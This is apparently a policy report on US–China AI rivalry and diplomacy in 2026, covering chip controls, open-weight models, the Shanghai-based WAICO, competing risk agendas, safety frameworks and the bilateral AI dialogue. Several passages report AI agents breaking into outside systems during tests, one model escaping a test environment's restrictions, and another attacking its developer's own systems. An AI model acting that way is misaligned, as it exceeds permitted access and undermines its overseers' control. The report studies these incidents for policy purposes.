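Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) described the chip issue as the most consequential and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. By then the United States had approved some sales of Nvidia's H200, on condition that the US government received a share of the revenue and that the chips passed through the United States for testing. The researchers thought China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market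 access. They argued that Beijing would see accepting as recognising American authority over the rules of the supply chain, and that the testing requirement raised fears that someone might tamper with the chips.

On this reasoning, a bigger quota under the same conditions would not satisfy China, because the discrimination would remain. The position also suits a government that wants to build up its own chipmakers, since it can turn down American chips on principle and still complain about the controls. The Fudan researchers predicted narrow technical consultations in stages rather than a sweeping relaxation of the controls.

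Xiao's requests are more modest. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, and to stop describing every development in AI as part of a rivalry. Xiao also wants researchers from the two countries to have places to meet, online or in third countries, without worrying that attending will make later travel harder. The United States could grant most of this without changing its export rules. The request about timing is the difficult one, because if a government promised to hold back restrictions before every meeting, the other side would have a reason to keep scheduling meetings.

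China also resists having to accept American rules. In May 2026, Bessent said in an interview reported by Reuters that the United States would apply its own standards and values to AI models and then spread them worldwide. Researchers at Fudan University took this as a sign that Washington hoped to use the bilateral talks to shape norms for other countries too. They were more comfortable with Bessent's plan to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. They thought both governments could agree on that threat, partly because the plan did not limit what either state could do.

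### Open-weight models as diplomacy

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model at the time of the Shanghai conference, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. At the conference, Xi urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons for publishing their models' weights, but this also gives Chinese diplomats something to offer that costs very little to copy.

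China gains influence gradually as other countries adopt its AI models. A software company in a developing country picks a Chinese model because it is good and nearly free, and builds a product on it. The company then needs tools, and perhaps cloud services, that work well with that model. Researchers at Fudan University think Chinese frameworks and cloud services may spread abroad with the models in this way. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote for DigiChina that China has a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while those countries lack cheap, open American alternatives.

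Some of the countries concerned see the same models as a route to independence. In *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA*, Pordeus León (2026) of the news agency Agência Brasil contrasted China's support for open-source models, which any organisation can adapt, with the American Pax Silica initiative. Both views are partly right. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it if relations with China worsen, whereas a closed model's owner can cut off a customer. But the ministry will probably want the next version too, and it needs computers to run either one. In Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), the sociologist Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira supported a closer alliance with China but said that Brazil lacked the infrastructure its researchers would need to stop relying on big foreign technology companies. Free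 models do not provide that infrastructure, and China is not well placed to provide it because it is short of advanced chips itself.

Beijing has strong reasons to oppose American limits on open-weight models, because a broad restriction would threaten both China's foreign influence and its companies' business. According to Xiao, US officials have considered additional security reviews of Chinese models and open-weight systems.

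China may yet limit the release of its own AI models. Schaefer says Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models because training keeps getting more expensive, which makes it tempting to charge for closed models, and because more capable models are more dangerous to release. She concluded from Xi's speech that China was not ready to give up open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies may publish. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models, and finds it unclear whether officials fear how the models might behave or the loss of Chinese know-how. If China did keep its best models from foreigners to protect its know-how, this would be an export control much like the ones it condemns.

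### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious proposal is a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li proposed it on the day he presented the Action Plan, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, present.

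According to the terms summarised in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software.

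*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) breaks down the original signatories by region. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China and 12 others, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
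| Africa | 10 countries, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by November, one more than the table shows, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The United States has not joined, and the table lists neither Canada nor any EU member state as a signatory. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the July ceremony, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments attended without signing.

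Some countries signed without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier, and its president then praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) called Brazil's membership a hedge. That fits the Brazilian government's position, as Xinhua described it, that the country should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western.

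Joining WAICO commits a country to very little. The Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) describes an agreement that covers the organisation's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Members remain free to cooperate with others, and WAICO will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on their development of AI. It will give priority to building members' abilities through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work.

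This differs from what China first described. In July 2025 the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Guidelines might have required members to make changes, while training courses and introductions to suppliers are easier to accept and also help Chinese companies find customers.

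Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He said China would set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. He made these promises on China's behalf and did not say that a country must join WAICO to benefit. The training programme is small, averaging fewer than eight places a year for each of roughly 130 developing countries. MAZU could matter more to a country that floods often and has no good warning system.

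WAICO is also further from operating than the July ceremony suggested. Xi told the conference that the organisation had "come into being", but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature did not ratify the agreement until 6 November. China was the first country to ratify it. Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still talking about preparing the organisation and getting it to operate.

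### Whether WAICO is mostly for show

Schaefer doubts that WAICO will achieve much until a broader range of countries joins, because China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology were not very successful. But she thinks this offer is more attractive than most, since many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they did not help build. More countries have signed since July, but none of them is a leading AI power.

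Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, questions whether China would keep its promises of equality and respect for other cultures when they conflict with its politics. Taiwan, for example, is developing a language model trained on its government data, indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

Other critics see China's plans as a serious threat. In 2025 Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council wrote that China ultimately wants to replace the current international order with one centred on state control. His colleague Kenton Thibaut described China's years of work to win developing countries' votes in UN bodies, alongside sales of Huawei's all-in-one "AI in a Box" packages, which often come with finance and training. Their view is hard to reconcile with the criticism that WAICO is an empty gesture. WAICO is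 most likely to gain real influence through its work on technical standards, because a country that builds its public services to a standard written in Shanghai will find it easier to buy Chinese equipment later.

Chinese officials reply that WAICO supports the UN. 孙 and 周 write that it will help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, and explore working with the UN and regional bodies. Guterres gave this some support at the conference, calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support carries some weight, but he had good reason to encourage a large country that speaks up for the UN while the United States rejects global governance of AI. His support also does not amount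 to saying that WAICO should make rules for countries outside it.

### Whether it fits with support for the UN

China has more to explain than the United States when it founds an organisation such as WAICO outside the UN, because it has claimed that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and Washington never has. Founding WAICO doesn't break any UN rule. Governments often set up organisations outside the UN, and the United States has done something similar, in a looser form, with Pax Silica.

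In 2023 the Chinese government supported discussing a new institution within the UN framework. WAICO instead grew out of a Chinese proposal at a Chinese conference. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China Economic Review's summary of a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as an effort to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". As founder and host, China will have more influence in WAICO than in a meeting of 193 states that includes the United States and its allies. In his Shanghai speech Xi asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role". This is milder than "main channel", the phrase China used after the Geneva talks in 2024, though the difference may only reflect a speechwriter's choice of words.

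Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council finds it ironic that China may now create an AI body similar to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. In the 2000s China and several other large developing countries objected to ICANN's role because they thought the United States controlled it.

China could fairly answer that the UN moves slowly, that the United States opposes giving it more power over AI, and that a smaller group can start training people sooner. As long as WAICO mainly trains people, it adds to the UN's work without competing with it. Standards are a more sensitive matter because a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), already writes them. China is also active in the ITU. In July 2026, a Chinese state research institute used an ITU summit to launch an international initiative on evaluating AI models, as Tanner and colleagues note.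 WAICO's members could bring their draft standards to the ITU for every country to debate and change. But if they settled the standards among themselves first and then voted as a bloc at the ITU, they would look much more like the exclusive groups that China condemned in 2023.

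## Which risks belong on the agenda: misuse, loss of control and unequal access

American and Chinese officials agree that AI can be dangerous, but much of their argument about which dangers to discuss is about who should have to change what they do. A government worried about criminals using AI proposes restrictions on those criminals, while one worried about losing control of AI has to restrict the companies that build it, including its own. Governments that complain about unequal access want others to lift restrictions.

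| Risk | Usual remedies | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Prosecution, checks on customers, limits on who may use a model | Criminals and terrorists, and legitimate users who lose access |
| Loss of control | Testing, monitoring, slower development | Each country's own leading developers |
| Unequal access | Looser export controls, shared models, training | Governments and companies that withhold technology, above all American ones |

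Misuse is the easiest of these risks for both governments to discuss, since terrorists and criminals do not take part in the talks. Bessent's plan to keep powerful models away from such groups had a Chinese counterpart in July, when the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks, as Xiao notes. Researchers had already taken up the subject. Tsinghua University's security centre discussed it with Brookings in Munich in February and then published a report on it, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026). In April a group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists warned that non-state actors with limited skills could have some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

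The term "non-state" excludes the two governments, which both have hackers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies that would carry out any agreement, suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be an easier place to start than cyberattacks. Neither government wants such weapons to spread to third parties, whereas recent revelations about Chinese operations against American infrastructure make hacking a sensitive subject. However, American officials most want to talk about cyberattacks.

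The table also doesn't always show where the burdens fall. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous model away from criminals usually has to keep it away from nearly everyone, and the people left out may complain of unequal access. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos had this effect in China.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public and set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but none was Chinese. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. The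 US government briefly restricted foreign access to both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and afterwards still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

There is a good case for denying Chinese institutions access. A model that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and Anthropic could not easily check how a foreign institution used it. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst who follows the talks, calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves but would still keep the question off the agenda.

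However, the exclusion also leaves weaknesses that criminals could use. When a Glasswing member repairs software used worldwide, Chinese users benefit as soon as they install the update, but software used mainly in China gets much less help. A few Californian programmers announced that they had used AI to create a self-spreading attack able to break into millions of accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

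Mythos made Chinese officials take AI safety more seriously, but they see the danger partly as a threat from America. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an essay on 13 September that Mythos and another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems China most depends on, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Since he named two American models, he was probably thinking about American spies as well as criminals. The essay listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

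Chinese researchers have also concluded that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society observes that people in Washington can easily hear this as a way of asking for sensitive American technology. Both interpretations may be right, because an outside tester needs access and a competitor would learn a lot from it.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July attack on Hugging Face was harder to describe as misuse, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test and no criminal had ordered it. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for AI agents. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls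 on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

OpenAI halted some internal activities involving a new model. On 18 August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Lawmakers in Congress stepped up work on what they called an "AI Kill Switch" bill. These responses all placed the burden on American developers, which matches what the table shows for loss of control.

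The breach also helped China's case for open-weight models. Hugging Face said it had analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had apparently also blocked a victim's requests. This is a drawback of safeguards that respond to the subject of a question, but it doesn't show that open models are safer overall, since attackers can use GLM-5.2 too.

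Chinese developers also have trouble controlling their models. The Straits Times reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. This makes it harder for Beijing to treat loss of control as an American problem, and for Washington to blame the danger on models in the wrong hands.

### What China says about loss of control

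In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese diplomats dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical. Four months later, experts from a Chinese government committee wrote that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The committee, TC260, writes the country's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The foreign ministry had led the delegation to Geneva, so the two positions came from different parts of the state.

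TC260 has updated the document every September:

- TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set out the main risks and general countermeasures, including the loss-of-control scenario. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called it a "toolbox" as opposed to a new law.
- Version 2.0 (2025) added a principle of preventing loss of control and warned of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. It covered terrorists learning to make weapons and criminals retraining open-weight models, and it proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.
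- TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at a growing pace, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. It adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

The language has become more urgent. In a commentary published on the internet regulator's website, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that version 2.0 of the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025). In the weeks before the September 2026 talks, the regulator itself warned of "extreme" loss-of-control risks. But version 3.0 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, and in the same month Beijing dismissed American calls to slow the technology down.

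None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies do not have to follow version 3.0, but regulators can judge them against it. That gives it some force, because companies in China depend on the regulator's goodwill. The framework has also led to formal standards. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

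China has gone further on agents. On 8 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry published a policy that Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes as the first in China to treat agents as a separate subject. The agencies ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and say that users should keep the final decision. They also name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

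### What Chinese developers must do

China's internet regulator can stop a company from offering a new chatbot to the public, which no American agency can ordinarily do. Companies have to register generative AI services with the regulator, and developers of large language models have to go through a security assessment. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. Chinese leaders would not need a new law to hold back a dangerous model.

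So far they have used these powers mostly for other purposes. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content had driven most of China's binding AI rules. Enforcement figures are consistent with this. The law firm Merits & Tree reported in its July 2026 bulletin, *人工智能月刊*, that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had penalised more than 14,000 products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark announced that month covers concerns such as data leaks and models making things up. These checks are reasonable, but a model could pass all of them and still be good at hacking banks' computer systems.

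China also lacks a government body with clear authority to test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks. In February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

Chinese AI companies publish little about their own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found safety results for only 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only nine of those models had results available by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also includes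 every release equally, so a minor model from 2021 counts as much as Kimi K3. A figure for only the most capable models of 2026 would better show how China handles catastrophic risk.

There were signs of change in early December 2026. MiniMax announced M4, a large model that had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and had attacked the company's own systems during tests. The company restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Both reports come from *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-affiliated Global Times, which had a strong incentive to present Chinese companies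 as responsible. Even so, these companies rely on open release to win users, so withholding part of a flagship model works against their commercial interests. MiniMax's arrangement also resembles Project Glasswing, except that foreign institutions are now the ones excluded.

### What the United States tests

The United States has better testers than China but gives them less power. Asia Society judges that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has more experience evaluating advanced models than any other part of the government. Developers take part voluntarily, and if CAISI found a model alarming, it could advise the company to wait but couldn't force it to.

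The Trump administration has not treated the centre as a priority. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented Trump's executive order on AI security. Under that order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency take the lead, and CAISI's parent body is only consulted, according to Tanner and colleagues.

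The order deals mainly with hacking. Asia Society warns that a process designed for cyber defence may miss dangers such as biological weapons or models that act on their own. One substantial programme against catastrophic misuse began under Biden and does not depend on the new order. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models, in a top-secret setting, for their ability to help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

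Even strict pre-release testing can come too late. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, before there was any release for the government to review. China's registration system has a similar weakness because it covers services that companies offer to the public. A government mainly worried about loss of control would want to know how companies use models internally, but neither government has yet set up a general system for finding out.

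Open-weight models are another gap. In August the White House said that Chinese open-weight models did not need to go through American safety tests, according to the Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). American officials can download and test such a model, but only once it is available to everyone. That weakens a policy meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals.

### Sincere concern or strategic positioning

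Each government accuses the other, more or less openly, of using safety as a pretext. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China fears "security" may become a tool to restrict its technological development. American sceptics can point out that "human control" is an easy slogan for China, which wants relief from export controls and a bigger role for the UN.

The Chinese framework offers some evidence for each view. TC260 said it wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build agreement among governments, and it published English translations, as one would expect for a diplomatic document. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for readers in China. China released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, and took a different, vaguer AI proposal to the UN. The framework had already led to domestic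 standards. They thought China still gave more weight to development than to risk, but that detailed technical work might be turning largely symbolic language into something more substantial.

Their argument is convincing about the experts who wrote the framework, but less so about the leaders who decide how much growth to give up for safety. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", enormously useful and manageable through regulation. He also said recent incidents and the pace of development had pushed the subject up the government's list of priorities. A government with that outlook could be sincerely worried about loss of control and still expect to deal with it later.

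American conduct is just as mixed. When asked about calls from leading American companies for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. His government's focus on misuse also justifies restricting Chinese access to American models, and it places few demands on American developers. But hackers are a real danger, and American officials would have good reason to worry about them even if China had no AI industry.

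Most governments' safety policies probably contain both sincere concern and strategic positioning, but conduct can help to tell them apart. The strongest evidence of sincere concern would be a government limiting its own developers when its rival had not agreed to do the same. It would also be evidence if a government promptly told its rival about an accident in one of its own laboratories, since the news would be embarrassing and could help a competitor. Testing for the particular danger that officials describe in speeches would count for more than testing in general. Observers could also watch whether Chinese officials keep talking about loss of control in meetings where chips are not under discussion, and whether American officials pass on warnings about software weaknesses that threaten Chinese hospitals as well as American ones.

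By these standards companies have so far done more than governments. Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI slowed its work after the breach, and MiniMax held back part of M4. Each may also have had commercial or legal reasons, such as avoiding liability or charging selected customers for better access. Beijing has published more about loss of control than Washington has, and it has the power to act on those concerns and may do so. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). If such a law required independent tests for dangerous abilities before a company published a model's weights, it would be the strongest evidence yet that China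 is willing to make sacrifices to act on its stated concerns.

### Competing proposals for the agenda

American specialists disagree about how much the talks should require of either country. MacCarthy and Schonander would require the least. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for finding and reducing a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Neither side would bargain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, meaning that each country adopts a safeguard because it finds it useful, whether or not the other does. Their list does not name loss of control, but some of the methods they want to share address it, including ways of keeping models inside safe environments.

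Triolo wants the two governments to agree on red lines and a mechanism for managing crises. His red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and the use of AI by non-state actors. Several of these would restrict the governments themselves as well as third parties. A rule on cyber operations would burden both countries, whereas one against model theft would fall mostly on China, given what American officials say about distillation.

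Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on China's development of AI in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would keep these talks separate from export controls, which he wants to tighten. Of the three proposals, his goes furthest to address loss of control, because it is the only one that would slow developers down. It is also the one Beijing is most likely to reject. Chinese officials already suspect that safety limits are meant to keep China behind, and tighter export controls would make it harder for China to buy chips.

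MacCarthy and Schonander think that both of the other plans ask too much before the governments trust each other enough. They have a point about McGuire's, but their own plan may be harder than it looks. The test that American agencies are designing to identify the most dangerous hacking models is classified, because publishing the threshold could reveal what those agencies know about attack and defence. American experts could still discuss general methods with Chinese experts, but they could not share the test that matters most to American policy.

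None of the three puts unequal access on the safety agenda. This suits Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander defend the omission as practical because a dispute over chips could take over the talks, as it did in Geneva. From Beijing's point of view, the talks would cover the two risks Americans care about and leave out the one that China and many developing countries put first.

A Chinese proposal suggests that the gap may be smaller among experts. Xiao proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and an agreed set of infrastructure to protect, which is close to Triolo's red lines. Xiao also wants a joint technical group on testing and incident reporting, much as MacCarthy and Schonander do. Xiao would add child protection and AI's effects on jobs as easy subjects for showing goodwill, and does not ask for chips in return.

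The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case for the crisis mechanism in particular. If agents from an American laboratory had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had little time to work out whether the US government had ordered the attack, and they might not have believed a public statement from the laboratory. Xiao recommends starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. The two governments could set these up without first agreeing on red lines or limiting any developer, but they would help only after an accident had happened.

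## What the two governments agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published both promises in September, after a summit in Washington. Most of the year's other results, including a November understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions, rest on what officials told reporters. Such remarks can still matter, but a government can reinterpret them more easily than a published text.

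### The May summit in Beijing

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed this on 19 May, saying that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. In Xinhua's report of his remarks, he gave no date or agenda for the talks and did not say who would lead them.

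That vagueness was typical of the summit. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. In late July the governments had still not set dates for the AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

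The talks had also moved to different officials. Diplomats led both delegations in 2024, but after the May summit researchers at Fudan University noted that trade negotiators now coordinated most AI issues. They saw a practical reason for this: the trade teams met often and had a fairly stable channel. They also expected the talks to lean towards export controls and model governance. The arrangement gives AI a place in meetings that both presidents care about, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt work on AI accidents.

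### The September talks and the Washington summit

On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations, where they also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

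Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Bessent said that week that officials would discuss the procedures for such alerts at their next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

The written commitments followed Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The White House published its version late on the last night of the visit, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own the next day, through Xinhua, as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are three sentences long and nearly identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater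 Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
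| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Change of name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Each government issued its own text, but the sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them. Neither passage mentions chips, the United Nations, testing models or limits on what companies may build. AI is seventh of eight items in the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

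The different names probably matter less than they seem to. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so both texts should cover the same events. But most people in the field use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, and by that definition the Hugging Face breach would not have been an "SI incident". Chinese officials still say "AI" in public, whatever Xi agreed to in private.

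The two texts give slightly different dates, so a meeting in October would have fit the American version but not the Chinese one. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York talks as the first.

Both also left "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the two sides to use the channel, and what each would tell the other. The Americans had suggested a threshold in New York, but the published text did not include it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

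### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, shortly before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said their meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected exchanges on testing methods and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed either subject.

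Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports both statements. Trump's was the bigger change, because in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of weakening American leadership. However, he gave no details, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to a limit on training new models.

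On 20 November, after he got home, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent first said the understanding covered "any" military decision made by AI, but he also said that no "major" military operation should start without a human being involved. The second, narrower version would allow a drone to pick its own target during a battle that a human had ordered. He also did not explain what counts as involvement, which could range from an officer spending an hour checking a target to one approving fifty targets in a minute.

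No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The leaders did announce agreements on energy and nuclear risks on the same trip, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Bessent may have described a real understanding that the two militaries still have to put in writing, or he may have made a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was. The understanding would cover far more weapons than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published, but it is weaker evidence of a commitment until Beijing confirms it.

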